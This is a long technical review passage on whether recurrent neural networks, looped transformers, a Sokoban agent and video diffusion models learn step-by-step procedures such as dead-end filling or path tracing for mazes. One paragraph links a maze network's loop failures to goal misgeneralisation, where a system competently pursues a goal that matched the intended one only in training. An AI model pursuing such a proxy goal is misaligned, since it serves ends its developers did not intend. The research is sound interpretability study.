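One network solved an 801-by-801 maze. The paper's main text lists 20,000 steps, but a caption in the appendix lists 10,000. The 20,000 figure is consistent with the depth of 100,004 layers given in both places, because each step with recall has five layers and four more layers lie outside the repeated block. However, the training mazes had no loops, and networks of this kind can fail on mazes that do.

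### Reaching the same answer from any starting state

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether networks could recover from a disrupted computation. After a network had run for 50 steps on one maze, they replaced its hidden state with one from a different maze. Networks without recall never recovered, but those with recall went on to solve at least 97 per cent of the original thirteen-by-thirteen mazes.

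Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, call this property path independence. A computation is path independent if it ends in the same behaviour for a given input, whatever state it starts from. Repeatedly adding 1 to a number is not path independent, because the result depends on the first number and on how many times the rule runs. Repeatedly adding 1 and halving the result is, because every starting number approaches 1:

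```
from 0:   0.5   0.75   0.875   0.9375  ...
from 9:   5     3      2       1.5     ...
```

A path-independent network reaches the same endpoint from any starting state. To be useful, it needs recall, meaning that it receives the maze again at every step. If it received the maze only as part of the starting state, its endpoint could not depend on the maze.

To measure the property, Anil and colleagues run a network on an input until it settles, then run it on the same input again, starting from the final hidden state of another input. They score how closely the two final states match in direction, with 1 for a perfect match. On thirteen-by-thirteen mazes, a network that scored 1.00 had an accuracy of 100 per cent, and one that scored 0.32 had an accuracy of 87 per cent. When the researchers searched for starting states that would mislead each network, the second network's accuracy fell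 to zero and the first's did not change.

Across many networks, those with higher path-independence scores tended to do better on harder problems. To test whether path independence caused the improvement, Anil and colleagues retrained 12 prefix-sum networks. Starting half the examples from random noise, or varying the number of steps, raised both the score and accuracy on longer strings. Penalizing networks for reaching the same final state from different starts lowered both. These results are stronger evidence of causation than the correlation alone, although each change to training could also affect accuracy in other ways.

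Path independence rules out some procedures. The hand-written flood fill of Earle and colleagues relies on how long each cell has been wet, so old counts from another maze would mislead its backward trace. A version that keeps recalculating distances would recover. Suppose the start always has the number 0, and at each step every other cell takes a number one higher than its lowest neighbour. In a corridor of four cells, with the start on the left, wrong numbers correct themselves in two steps:

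```
old numbers       0  5  1  1
after one step    0  1  2  2
after two steps   0  1  2  3
```

A network that recovers from a swapped hidden state might therefore compute distances this way, but it is unlikely to be running the hand-written version.

### Limits in newer recurrent transformers

Researchers have since repeated the test on looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained small models to combine facts in a single forward pass, as in finding the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". With extra loops, the models followed longer chains of made-up facts than any in training, which ordinary transformers struggled to do. Too many loops again made the answers worse. Varying the number of loops during training gave the best results on long chains. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers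 via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports that random loop counts also make results more consistent across training runs.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, explain why adding loops can first help and then harm performance. They trained a simplified model to identify which vertices of a graph are connected, using three loops on separate paths of four vertices, then tested it on two separate paths of 16. With six loops it classified every pair correctly. With fewer it missed real connections, and with more it reported false connections between the two paths.

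Each loop triples the number of steps covered, as in the related model of Ye and colleagues. Three loops cover 27 steps, more than the 15 edges between the ends of a path, but the signal spreads out like heat and is too faint at the far end to count as a connection. More loops correct this. However, training with a fixed number of loops also leaves a slight bias towards treating all vertices as connected, and every further loop compounds it. After t loops, the information that comes from the graph itself is multiplied by

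```
g ^ ((3^t - 1) / 2)
```

where g is a number that training sets slightly below 1. With an illustrative value of 0.999, the factor is 0.99 after three loops, 0.69 after six and 0.04 after eight. By then the model can hardly tell the two paths apart. Yang and colleagues proved that a trained model of this kind has a limited range of loop counts that work, and that training with more loops widens it. The proof covers a model without several standard transformer parts, so other networks may overthink for different reasons.

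Stability alone is not enough. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work in which stable looped transformers with recall still failed on problems unlike those in training. A stable final state is also useful only when the answer stays the same. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that a stable state is the wrong target for a model that must keep advancing a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells update by a fixed rule at every step.

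### Extra time before a move in Sokoban

In a maze puzzle, the network can revise its route until the last step, but in Sokoban a single wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets, one box at a time, but can never pull them. A box in a corner cannot be moved again, so the level is lost unless the corner is a target. A box against an outer wall can only slide along it, so the level is lost if that wall has no free target. Boxes can also block one another. Extra computing time should therefore be most useful before the first push.

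In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) to play Sokoban from rewards alone, without a built-in search algorithm or a component for predicting the game. A ConvLSTM is a convolutional layer with a memory, and learned gates control how much of its old state it keeps. The main version stacks three of these layers and runs the stack three times before every move, so information passes through nine layers per move. The hidden state carries over to the next move, so a computation can continue while the agent is walking.

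Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects on behaviour: good performance on new levels, learning from limited data and better results with more computing time. After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99 per cent of new levels of the standard difficulty, compared with 96 per cent for a large feed-forward network. On levels with seven boxes instead of four, its success rate fell by only 3.5 per cent.

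Researchers tested the effect of extra computing time by making the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The network received the same picture at each step and updated its hidden state, but its chosen moves had no effect. This raised the success rate by about 5 per cent on medium levels, each of which an earlier, smaller network had failed ten times. A simpler recurrent network without convolutions did not improve with the extra steps.

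Later replications support the finding. Bush and colleagues observed similar planning-like behaviour in a DRC they trained separately. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that six extra steps raised the success rate on medium levels by 4.7 per cent, and that the rate declined slightly beyond 16 steps. The levels that needed extra steps tended to have longer solutions. On levels that the network could solve only with the six extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early when it didn't have them. The extra steps seem to have prevented it from taking an immediate reward that made the rest of the level impossible.

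Most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million of about two billion training steps. It kept growing slightly on hard levels until about 200 million steps, but slowly shrank on medium levels. The decline may have occurred because the network became better at delaying its first push on its own.

The agent does sometimes delay. It walks in a circle and returns to the same square without touching a box, although every move costs points. Most of these cycles begin in the first five moves of a level. Taufeeque and colleagues give several reasons to think that they provide computing time:

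- Six forced waiting steps at the start removed about 75 per cent of the early cycles.
- When the researchers replaced each cycle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 moves in at least 60 per cent of levels.
- When they retrained the network with an option to stand still, it used this option more as they made it cheaper than moving. The total time spent waiting or circling stayed about the same.

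Taufeeque and colleagues call the agent's pacing deliberate, but a probe of its hidden state could barely detect whether the agent was moving in a cycle. A safer interpretation is that training rewarded a habit of delaying when more computation was useful.

### Other reasons why extra steps might help

A network could benefit from extra steps by pooling guesses. Suppose that at every step it guesses afresh which way to turn at each junction of a maze, each guess is right 60 per cent of the time, and it follows the majority. With one guess per junction, it solves 36 per cent of mazes with two junctions and fewer than 1 per cent of those with ten. With 101 independent guesses per junction, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, so it solves about 96 per cent of the two-junction mazes and 81 per cent of the ten-junction ones. The extra steps help more on the longer mazes, even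 though the network never follows a route to see where it leads.

Real networks are unlikely to gain this much, because successive steps process the same maze and tend to repeat the same mistakes. Timing can also help distinguish pooling from a procedure. Bansal and colleagues flipped one bit of a prefix-sum problem after the network had solved it. The later the bit was in the string, the sooner the network recovered, and the relationship was roughly linear. A correction moving along the string at a steady speed would produce this pattern, but pooling guesses would give no reason to expect it.

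Extra steps might also just give the hidden state time to settle. A DRC starts each level with an empty memory, and its first few outputs may be unreliable for that reason alone. The simpler recurrent network also started with an empty memory, but extra steps did not help it, which is evidence against this explanation but does not rule it out. A network can also settle without comparing alternatives. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) concludes that HRM, a recurrent puzzle solver, stays in the first stable state it reaches, even if that state gives a wrong solution.

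The Sokoban evidence also supports some kind of planning more strongly than it supports search. If the DRC explored positions much as the search algorithm A* does, it should need more extra steps on levels where A* examines more positions, but Taufeeque and colleagues found only a weak relationship. They adapted the network to larger grids and tested it on long zigzag corridors. It solved every size up to 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16 onwards, however many steps they added. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the best. It could still be searching with different heuristics from those of A*.

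A network can also fail this test because its architecture can't use extra steps, however it solves problems. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a feed-forward network on Sokoban and could read its future box movements from its hidden state about as accurately as in the DRC. The feed-forward network keeps no memory between moves, so showing it the first picture again only repeats the same calculation. The path-merging transformers of Saparov and colleagues do search, but they can't be given extra steps either.

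## Comparing a maze solver with dead-end filling

Extra recurrent steps can show that a network works through a maze gradually, but not which procedure it uses. Dead-end filling is a candidate for the maze networks of Bansal and colleagues. It gives wrong answers on some mazes, so a network that uses it should give the same wrong answers on those mazes.

### Closing cells until the route is left

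A dead end is an open cell with only one open neighbour. As *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) notes, removing such a cell preserves the solution and can make its neighbour a new dead end. Dead-end filling repeats this until no dead ends remain, but never closes the start or the goal. In the five-by-five maze used earlier, it can begin at two places, the top right corner and the tip of the bottom left branch. Each number below is the round in which a cell closes:

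```
S . . # 1
# # . # 2
4 5 . . .
3 # # # .
2 1 # G .
```

After five rounds no more cells can close, and the ten remaining cells form the nine-move route. Flood fill took nine rounds just to reach the goal. Dead-end filling also needs no stored numbers or backward trace, because whether a cell closes depends only on which of its neighbours are still open.

The running times differ too. Flood fill covers the distance from start to goal, while dead-end filling works back along the longest side branch. In a single winding corridor of 500 cells, with the start and goal at its ends, flood fill takes 499 rounds and dead-end filling takes none, because there are no side branches to fill.

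Dead-end filling solves every maze without loops, because such a maze has exactly one route between any two cells. Any cell off the route from start to goal is on a branch that ends somewhere, so the method eventually fills it. Each cell between start and goal on the route stays open because it always has an open neighbour on either side. Bansal and colleagues trained only on mazes without loops, where dead-end filling and flood fill both give the correct answer, so a network gained nothing by learning to compare route lengths.

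Opening the wall to the left of the goal creates a loop:

```
S . . # 1
# # . # 2
. . . . .
. # # # .
. . . G .
```

From the centre, the goal is now five moves away to the right and seven to the left. The short branch at the top right still closes, but every cell on the loop has at least two open neighbours. The procedure therefore stops after two rounds with the whole loop marked, including six cells that aren't on the shortest route. Flood fill would still find that route, because its distances to the goal decrease steadily from the centre only along the shorter side. Dead-end filling can even keep a loop that is on no route, because a side corridor that ends in a ring has no dead end.

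### An algorithm inferred from pictures

In February 2023, a researcher at FAR AI, an AI safety organisation, trained the recurrent network of Bansal and colleagues on nine-by-nine mazes and ran it on a 33-by-33 one. The aim was to find a small network that plans, as an example of a mesa-optimiser. The researcher plotted the output at each of 40 recurrent steps, showing how strongly the network favoured "on the route" over "off the route" for each pixel, and inferred roughly this procedure:

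1. Give the start and goal a positive mark, and give each dead end a negative one.
2. Spread the marks along the corridors.
3. At a junction, wait until marks have arrived from all but one of its corridors.
4. Send a positive mark down the last corridor if any of the arriving marks was positive, and otherwise a negative one.

The researcher learned only afterwards that this method was already known as dead-end filling. That makes the interpretation a little more credible, since nobody was trying to fit the pictures to a named algorithm. *understanding mesa optimization using toy models* describes similar behaviour in a recurrent convolutional network and calls it "back-filling". At each step, that network seems to discard cells with only one remaining neighbour, except the start and goal.

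The version with travelling marks also fits an earlier result better than the textbook version does. When Bansal and colleagues swapped in the hidden state from another maze, networks with recall recovered. A rule that only closes cells could not recover, because any cell the old state had wrongly closed would stay closed. The version with travelling marks can recover if every cell keeps recomputing what it sends, because the dead ends get their correct marks back from the picture of the maze and the corrections spread inward.

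Still, this evidence comes from one network's output on one maze. The researcher considered the procedure technically a learned optimiser, because it can connect any two points, but too narrow to teach much about more capable optimisers. Calling it an optimiser is debatable, because Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires search, and dead-end filling isn't search. The experiment started the work that led to interpreting the Sokoban network.

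### Three changes to the test mazes

*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on a much larger scale. It used the best maze networks that two other teams had trained, DT-Net from Bansal and colleagues and PI-Net from Anil and colleagues. Each has about 780,000 weights. PI-Net is an implicit network, which means a solver looks for a hidden state that another step would leave unchanged, and the network produces its answer from that state.

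Both networks learned from the same nine-by-nine mazes, which had no loops and a start with exactly one open neighbour. Earlier tests had changed only the size. Knutson and colleagues also added loops and changed the number of open neighbours at the start. They counted an answer as correct only if it was a shortest valid route.

With 3,000 recurrent steps, DT-Net solved all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99 by 99. PI-Net was nearly perfect on the smaller mazes but got worse beyond 59 by 59, and running it for 3,000 steps instead of 1,000 made no difference.

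To add loops, the researchers removed each remaining wall between neighbouring cells with a fixed probability. A loop-free maze already connects all its cells, so every removed wall creates a loop. DT-Net's accuracy dropped rapidly as this probability rose above zero, and PI-Net's results were nearly identical. Running DT-Net for more than 30 steps did not help. Dead-end filling would not benefit from extra steps either, since more rounds cannot break a loop.

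### Why shared mistakes count for more

When DT-Net failed on mazes with loops, it left the loops in its answer. Knutson and colleagues therefore programmed dead-end filling and compared its output with DT-Net's on about 143,000 mazes with different sizes and numbers of loops. The outputs matched on 98.8 per cent of the mazes, including some where both were wrong, and differed on roughly 1,700.

Matching answers on loop-free mazes say almost nothing about the method. Those mazes have only one correct answer, so any two working solvers will agree. There are many ways to be wrong about a loop, however. In the maze above, a faulty solver might mark the longer side, lose a few cells from the shorter one or join the two sides in the wrong place. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a network using dead-end filling would produce the algorithm's picture 98 per cent of the time on any maze. A network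 using some rival method would also produce it 98 per cent of the time on loop-free mazes, but only 10 per cent of the time on mazes with loops. Each match then changes the odds in favour of dead-end filling by a factor of

```
match on a loop-free maze:   0.98 / 0.98 = 1
match on a maze with loops:  0.98 / 0.10 = 9.8
```

Multiplying by 9.8 again for every maze in the sample would be wrong, because the mistakes are mostly of one kind and so are not independent. A rival method that leaves loops marked for some other reason would match all of them. Testing thousands of mazes does show that the pattern is regular.

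PI-Net was trained on the same loop-free mazes as DT-Net and lost accuracy on loops almost exactly as DT-Net did, but its agreement with dead-end filling was low. So DT-Net's close match with the algorithm's mistakes is not an automatic result of training on loop-free mazes or of failing on loops about that often.

PI-Net's answers often looked like those of dead-end filling with some stretches missing, especially on large mazes and those with many loops. Knutson and colleagues suggest that PI-Net has also learned to approximate dead-end filling, though less successfully. This interpretation seems generous, because several different methods could produce a route with gaps. The evidence from DT-Net is strong because the match is exact.

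A network could match the outputs of dead-end filling exactly and still rule out cells in a different order. Knutson and colleagues say that DT-Net "emulates" dead-end filling, and distinguish this from the stronger claim that its intermediate steps match too. As some evidence for the stronger claim, they cite *Algorithm Design for Learned Algorithms*, a 2023 paper by Schwarzschild and others. The pictures from FAR AI also support it. Another test would be to count the steps DT-Net needs. If it fills dead ends, that number should depend on the length of the longest side branch, and a long route without branches should take hardly any steps.

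### A start with several exits

The remaining change looks harmless. In the original five-by-five maze, suppose the start is at the centre, where it has three open neighbours:

```
1 2 3 # 1
# # 4 # 2
4 5 S . .
3 # # # .
2 1 # G .
```

Dead-end filling again finishes in five rounds and leaves the correct route. It never closes the start, so it doesn't matter how many exits the start has. But when the start could have several neighbours, DT-Net's accuracy on nine-by-nine mazes dropped to 0.72 and PI-Net's to 0.94, although both networks had scored 1.00 when the start had a single exit.

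The figure of 0.72 probably understates the problem. According to the appendix to Knutson and colleagues' paper, the program chose the start at random from all cells except the goal and those next to it, so some starts in this test were still dead ends. Dead ends have only one exit, and accuracy fell as the number of exits rose.

The share of failures stayed fairly stable as the mazes grew. If the network risked a new mistake at every junction, it should have failed more often on larger mazes, so the fault is probably near the start. The examples in the appendix mostly fit this, with many mistakes in or right beside the start cell. But some answers were missing large parts of the route, and Knutson and colleagues found no clear difference between the mazes the networks solved and those they failed.

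One possible explanation is that DT-Net learned a shortcut. In training, the start had a single exit, so the cell next to it was always on the route (unless it was the goal). A network could learn to mark that cell immediately, without checking whether the corridor beyond it is a dead end. With three exits, that rule would mark cells in the wrong corridors. DT-Net would then be running something close to dead-end filling, plus a rule about the start that never caused an error in training.

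The failure also doesn't show that DT-Net uses a different method on ordinary mazes, because a network can apparently follow a procedure on familiar mazes but not on unfamiliar ones. In *When Intermediate Supervision Doesn’t Help*, researchers taught recurrent convolutional networks to follow search strategies from computer science. The networks reproduced those strategies on test mazes, but their performance collapsed on mazes with different topologies.

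Knutson and colleagues asked whether such networks learn "a correct and interpretable algorithm that scales to harder problems", and answered "partially". In their abstract, they are more cautious and write that it remains uncertain whether any of the models has truly learned an algorithm. "Partially" seems a fair description of the range of mazes on which DT-Net matches dead-end filling. When the start is a dead end, the two give nearly the same output at many maze sizes, with or without loops, but they often don't when the start is elsewhere.

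A correct program for dead-end filling works however many exits the start has. By definition, the algorithm leaves the start unfilled, and DT-Net seems to have learned this rule only for the kind of start in its training mazes. A safer conclusion is that DT-Net computes almost the same answers as dead-end filling on a restricted set of mazes, probably by similar steps. Matching outputs alone could not establish whether the steps are similar, however many mazes the researchers tested.

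### Retraining with loops

If dead-end filling is good enough for single-route mazes, adding loops to the training data should push networks toward another method. Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on nine-by-nine mazes, with different probabilities of removing a wall to create loops. They used DT-Net again but replaced PI-Net, whose training code they found hard to adapt, with a simpler implicit network, IT-Net. Their baseline was a 30-layer feed-forward network.

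DT-Net's overall accuracy jumped when the probability rose from 0 to just 0.01. Knutson and colleagues describe this as the effect of loops in a tiny fraction of the training mazes, but the fraction is larger than the probability suggests. A nine-by-nine picture represents a five-by-five grid of cells with walls or passages between them. Such a grid has 40 possible passages, and a loop-free maze uses 24, which leaves 16 walls that could disappear:

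```
share of mazes with a loop = 1 - (1 - p)^16

p = 0.001:   1.6%
p = 0.01:   14.9%
p = 0.1:    81.5%
```

At 0.01, then, about one training maze in seven contained a loop. That is still a modest change for such a large effect.

In *Generalizing with neural networks on mazes*, a thesis on the same work, Knutson (2025) concluded that the jump indicates a switch in the algorithm the model learns to emulate. The later paper calls it only a possible indication, and the other results justify that caution. As the researchers added more loops, overall accuracy rose but the networks got worse at extrapolating to larger mazes. The networks' answers also became less consistent, and the researchers could not match them to any known algorithm. By contrast, DT-Net trained without loops solved the larger loop-free mazes perfectly.

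DT-Net gave wrong answers on mazes with loops, yet it also behaved the most like an algorithm. Knutson and colleagues suggest that such networks may learn the simplest algorithm that fits the training data. They connect this with goal misgeneralisation, where a system competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Here the intended answer was the shortest route, but DT-Net marks whatever remains after it removes the dead ends.

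Simplicity can't fully explain this, because architecture also matters. IT-Net, trained only on mazes without loops, solved mazes with loops better than the other networks did. In one example, its route differed from the reference answer but had the same minimal length. In another, it marked a single valid route of length 11, although the shortest was 8. Dead-end filling would have kept both sides of the loop.

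### A hidden state that keeps cycling

Dead-end filling comes to rest once there is nothing left to close. DT-Net's hidden state usually doesn't. Knutson and colleagues ran the networks for 3,400 steps on loop-free mazes and examined the last 400 hidden states. They used topological data analysis, which here counts how many separate clusters the states form and how many closed loops they trace. For DT-Net, the number of mazes out of 100 with each kind of behaviour was:

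| Maze size | Settles at one point | Alternates between two points | Alternates between two loops | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 by 9 | 15 | 79 | 0 | 6 |
| 19 by 19 | 0 | 88 | 5 | 7 |
| 29 by 29 | 0 | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| 39 by 39 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 49 by 49 | 0 | 98 | 2 | 0 |
| 59 by 59 | 0 | 98 | 2 | 0 |

PI-Net always settled at a fixed point, a state that no longer changes. DT-Net mostly ended in a limit cycle, a repeating sequence of states, yet it solved all of the larger mazes, and PI-Net did not solve them all. Knutson and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and the kind of final behaviour. The final layers can turn many different hidden states into the same picture, so the answer can stay the same while the hidden state keeps changing.

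This is compatible with path independence, because the final behaviour that all starting states share can be a cycle. It is harder to reconcile with Bansal and colleagues' view that their network extrapolates because it converges to a fixed point. Dead-end filling is also at best an incomplete account of what happens inside DT-Net, because nothing in the algorithm corresponds to the alternation.

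Cycles also occur in other networks. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) studies them in networks that move through mazes step by step, and *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes similar cycles in language models. By contrast, in *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026), one setting made a puzzle-solving network converge within a few steps to a unique fixed point that no longer solved the puzzle.

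Programs often stop a recurrent network once its hidden state changes by less than a set amount between steps. This rule never stops a network whose hidden state alternates between two distant points, even if its answer has long been correct.

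## Watching a route form during computation

The order in which parts of a route appear inside a network is more direct evidence of its procedure than matching answers, because different procedures mark the same cells at different times. In the original five-by-five maze, the corridor splits at the centre, with the goal to the right and a dead end to the left. The table gives the round in which each procedure first marks three of the cells:

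| Procedure | Cell right of the centre | Cell left of the centre | Last cell before the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path tracing from the start | 5 | never | 8 |
| Flood fill from the start | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Flood fill from both ends | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| One-shot guess | 1, then sharper | 1 or never | 1, then sharper |

Path tracing never enters the wrong branch, so something else must choose the correct branch at the centre before the trace can continue. If a network's visible activity only ever follows the correct route, the network probably makes that choice somewhere the picture doesn't show.

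A one-shot guess can also look like tracing. Suppose the evidence for every cell grows from the first step, but faster near the start:

```
after step        1   2   3   4   5   6
near the start    3   6   9  12  15  18
halfway           2   4   6   8  10  12
near the goal     1   2   3   4   5   6
```

If a picture coloured each cell once its evidence reached 6, the three cells would appear at steps 2, 3 and 6, and the route would seem to spread from cell to cell even though none of them depends on its neighbours. Comparing each cell with its own final value removes this illusion, because all three pass 70 per cent of their final values at step 5.

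### Attention that follows the route

The Continuous Thought Machine (CTM), a recurrent network from Sakana AI, produces pictures that look a lot like path tracing. In *Continuous Thought Machines*, Darlow, Regan and colleagues (2025) trained it on 45,000 mazes of 39 by 39 pixels. A convolutional network first turns the maze into a ten-by-ten grid of features, which stays fixed while the CTM runs for 75 recurrent steps, called ticks. At each tick, the CTM uses attention to read from the grid, updates its neurons and outputs a complete route as a list of 100 moves, each left, right, up, down or wait.

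Each neuron has its own small network, which processes the last 25 signals the neuron received. The CTM computes its answer from the synchronisation between neurons, not from their current values. To measure synchronisation for a selected pair of neurons, it multiplies their two activities at each tick and adds up the products so far. Similar sums determine the query, the set of numbers that directs attention at the next tick.

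Darlow and colleagues averaged attention over the network's 16 heads and found that it moved along the route from start to goal. In one maze with a route much longer than 100 moves, they ran the network for twice as many ticks as in training. The attention continued along the rest of the route, although training had never scored a move beyond the hundredth. This is the best evidence that the network learned a procedure, because nothing in a memorised sequence of 75 attention shifts would make it continue correctly.

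The output has no room for the extra moves in long routes, so the researchers moved the start to the end of the predicted route and ran the network again. With these restarts, the network was nearly perfect on 39-by-39 mazes at any route length, but less accurate on 99-by-99 ones. A network that guessed each stretch of 100 moves all at once could also pass this test.

Sakana AI's *Introducing Continuous Thought Machines* presents path tracing as a strategy that emerged through learning, without explicit design. The training score doesn't depend on where attention goes. For each maze, it averages the error at the tick with the lowest error and the error at the tick where the network was most certain. The answer can therefore arrive at any tick and doesn't have to build up in order.

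However, Darlow and colleagues also used a curriculum that favours building the route from the start. The score counts only the opening moves that the network already predicts correctly, plus the next five, so a network that gets the first 12 right is scored on 17. This rewards a method that extends the route a little at a time, and a method that works back from the goal would gain little early in training. The curriculum was not sufficient on its own, because LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, were also trained with it, and the best of them began to fail after about 20 moves. Training a CTM without the curriculum, or with one that grows from the goal, would show how much the curriculum contributes to the order in which the route forms.

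The attention could also follow a route that the network has already worked out, perhaps to check the walls. The CTM outputs a full route at every tick, so researchers could test this without intervention by checking whether the moves ahead of the attention are already correct.

A stronger test would change the maze during the computation. While the attention is still near the start, the researcher replaces the grid of features with one from a maze that differs only far ahead, where a different branch leads to the goal. If the network computes the route as its attention moves, its answer should take the new branch. If the answer still takes the old branch, the network had selected it before the attention got there.

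Darlow and colleagues report no such intervention on mazes, but *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (Hannagan, 2026) intervenes on the attention of a CTM that classifies photographs. Its attention moves over each photograph in what looks like careful inspection. Replacing its queries at every tick with those from another photograph lowered accuracy only from 72.3 to 67.5 per cent, while holding the query at its first value lowered it to 48.0 per cent. Accuracy therefore depends on the attention moving, but much of the movement follows a schedule shared by all photographs. At the first tick, a linear probe could already identify which of 50 classes a photograph belonged to with 79 per cent accuracy.

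The maze network can't rely on a shared schedule as much, because its attention follows a different route in each maze. But the photograph result is still a good reason not to infer what a sequence does from how it looks.

### Activity that spreads along a curve

A network can solve a route task by tracing alone when the route has no forks. In *Recurrent neural networks that learn multi-step visual routines with reinforcement learning*, Mollard, Wacongne and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a task adapted from experiments with monkeys. Two curves lie on a 15-by-15 grid, and each has a blue pixel at one end. The network must choose the blue pixel on the curve that starts with a red pixel, and its only feedback is a reward for choosing correctly.

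In trained networks, both curves produce the same activity at first. Extra activity then starts at the red pixel and spreads along its curve until it reaches the blue pixel. To reach 85 per cent accuracy, the networks needed at least 2 steps for curves of five pixels and 13 for curves of nine. They also did better than chance on curves of 13 pixels, four pixels longer than any in training.

Mollard and colleagues recorded when the difference between a unit's responses to the two curves passed 70 per cent of its maximum, a measure that avoids the illusion described above. Units seven pixels from the start passed that threshold later than units two pixels from it.

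Earlier recordings from the primary visual cortex of monkeys show a similar order. Neurons there respond equally to both curves at first. After about 130 milliseconds, the response to the correct curve becomes stronger, and this happens later for neurons that respond to parts farther along the curve.

The order also changed with the task. When the networks had to find a marker of a given colour and then trace the curve attached to it, the extra activity appeared at the marker before it spread along the curve. When they had to trace a curve to discover which colour to look for, it appeared on the curve first. The monkeys' neurons showed the same reversal. These tasks were harder to learn, and only 19 of 24 networks learned the first and 16 the second.

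Much of the step-by-step spread was built in, though. Between the hidden layers, each unit connects only to its own position and the four neighbouring ones. A gate also keeps the spreading units inactive wherever the picture has no pixel, so the activity can't spread onto the background. The networks still had to learn to start the activity at the red pixel and use its spread to make the choice.

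The curriculum also mattered here, starting with very short curves and lengthening them one pixel at a time. The learning signal travels back from the chosen pixel. On curves five pixels longer than those already learned, the signal no longer distinguished the correct curve from the other at their starting points, so the networks could not learn from these longer curves.

A researcher could test whether the choice depends on the spread by silencing the units at one point on the correct curve. The extra activity should stop there, and the network should choose the wrong blue pixel about half the time. Silencing the same number of units elsewhere should cause far fewer errors.

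In *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models*, Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to judge whether a path connects two marked places in a maze, a task with a simpler, yes-or-no answer. Training scored only the network's final state, and it was correct on 99 per cent of new mazes. Activity started at both marks and gradually filled the corridors connected to them, which resembles flood fill from both ends more than path tracing.

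The network's output includes a measure of uncertainty, which the researchers added up over all the steps to get a decision time. When a path connected the marks, decision time correlated at 0.84 with path length, but only at 0.39 with the straight-line distance between them. If the network follows corridors at all, its decision time must depend somewhat on path length, because its connections cover only a few pixels per step.

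The number of T-junctions on the path had no detectable effect on the network's decision time, although junctions slow people down in mazes. A search that tries one branch at a time should take longer when there are more junctions, but a search that spreads into all branches at once need not. Goetschalckx and colleagues cautiously suggest that their network may explore many paths in parallel.

They compared the network with people on a related task, deciding whether two dots lie on the same object. The arrangements that slowed people down also slowed the network. But across individual pictures where the dots were on the same object, the correlation between human reaction time and the network's decision time was only 0.31. This is evidence that distance affects both people and the network, but only weak evidence that they use the same procedure.

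### Video models that settle on a route early

Researchers can ask a video diffusion model to solve a maze by generating a video of a character walking through it one cell at a time. The model starts with random noise for all the frames and refines the whole video at each of a series of denoising steps, so the order of the character's moves doesn't show the order of the model's computation.

Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026), in *Video Models Reason Early*, looked at the denoising steps instead. In training, the models receive mixtures of a clean video and noise, and learn to predict the difference between the two. At any step, this prediction also gives an estimate of the finished video:

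```
mixture          x = (1 - t) * clean + t * noise
prediction       v = noise - clean
estimated video    = x - t * v
```

Here t falls from 1 to 0 as the noise disappears. Suppose one value in the clean video is 0.8, the noise is -0.4 and t is 0.75. The mixture is then -0.1 and the correct prediction is -1.2, so the estimate is -0.1 - 0.75 × (-1.2) = 0.8, the clean value. The models apply this to a compressed form of the video, and a decoder turns the result into pictures. Early predictions are imprecise, so the first pictures are blurry, but they often show the character's route.

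Newman and colleagues used mazes in which an elf has to reach a gift without stepping into a lake. They measured how much movement the estimated video contained in each cell, then compared the resulting map with the one from the finished video. For the model Wan2.2-14B, the similarity across 163 four-by-four mazes averaged 93 per cent by step 5 of 40 and was nearly perfect by step 10.

The 93 per cent is an average similarity, not the share of routes that were final by step 5, so some routes could still change after that. For example, two six-cell routes that share five cells would be 83 per cent similar if every cell contained equal movement. The map also adds up movement over all frames, so it shows where the elf goes but not in what order.

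An intervention by Newman and colleagues supports the conclusion that the route forms early. They took the estimated video at a chosen step, added noise again and let the model finish. The new routes differed from the original by at most 25 per cent on their measure, compared with 68 per cent for videos that started from different noise. Fresh noise removes most of what the mixture contained besides the estimated video, so the estimate must carry much of the information about the route. In this respect the evidence is stronger than for the CTM, where nobody has shown that the visible sequence affects the answer.

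The early route is often wrong. Candidates chosen at random solved 40.7 per cent of the four-by-four mazes and 1.8 per cent of the ten-by-ten ones. When a separate program scored the estimated videos early on and kept the best two, the success rates rose to 90.7 and 9.9 per cent. The program used the locations of the lakes and the gift, so here much of the choosing between routes happened outside the model.

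These results are consistent with the network guessing a route in one step and refining it in later ones, but they don't rule out search. Five denoising steps are five passes through a very large network, which could compare routes during those passes. Newman and colleagues also found that routes settled later in larger mazes, as one would expect if longer routes take more computation.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe something closer to search in *Demystifying Video Reasoning*. They mostly studied a version of Wan2.2 trained further on reasoning videos, and estimated the finished video in the same way. In one maze, the early estimates showed a robot taking both the upper and the lower route, and the upper one then faded. Of the 200 examples they inspected from various tasks, 72 per cent showed several candidate answers at once, side by side or overlapping.

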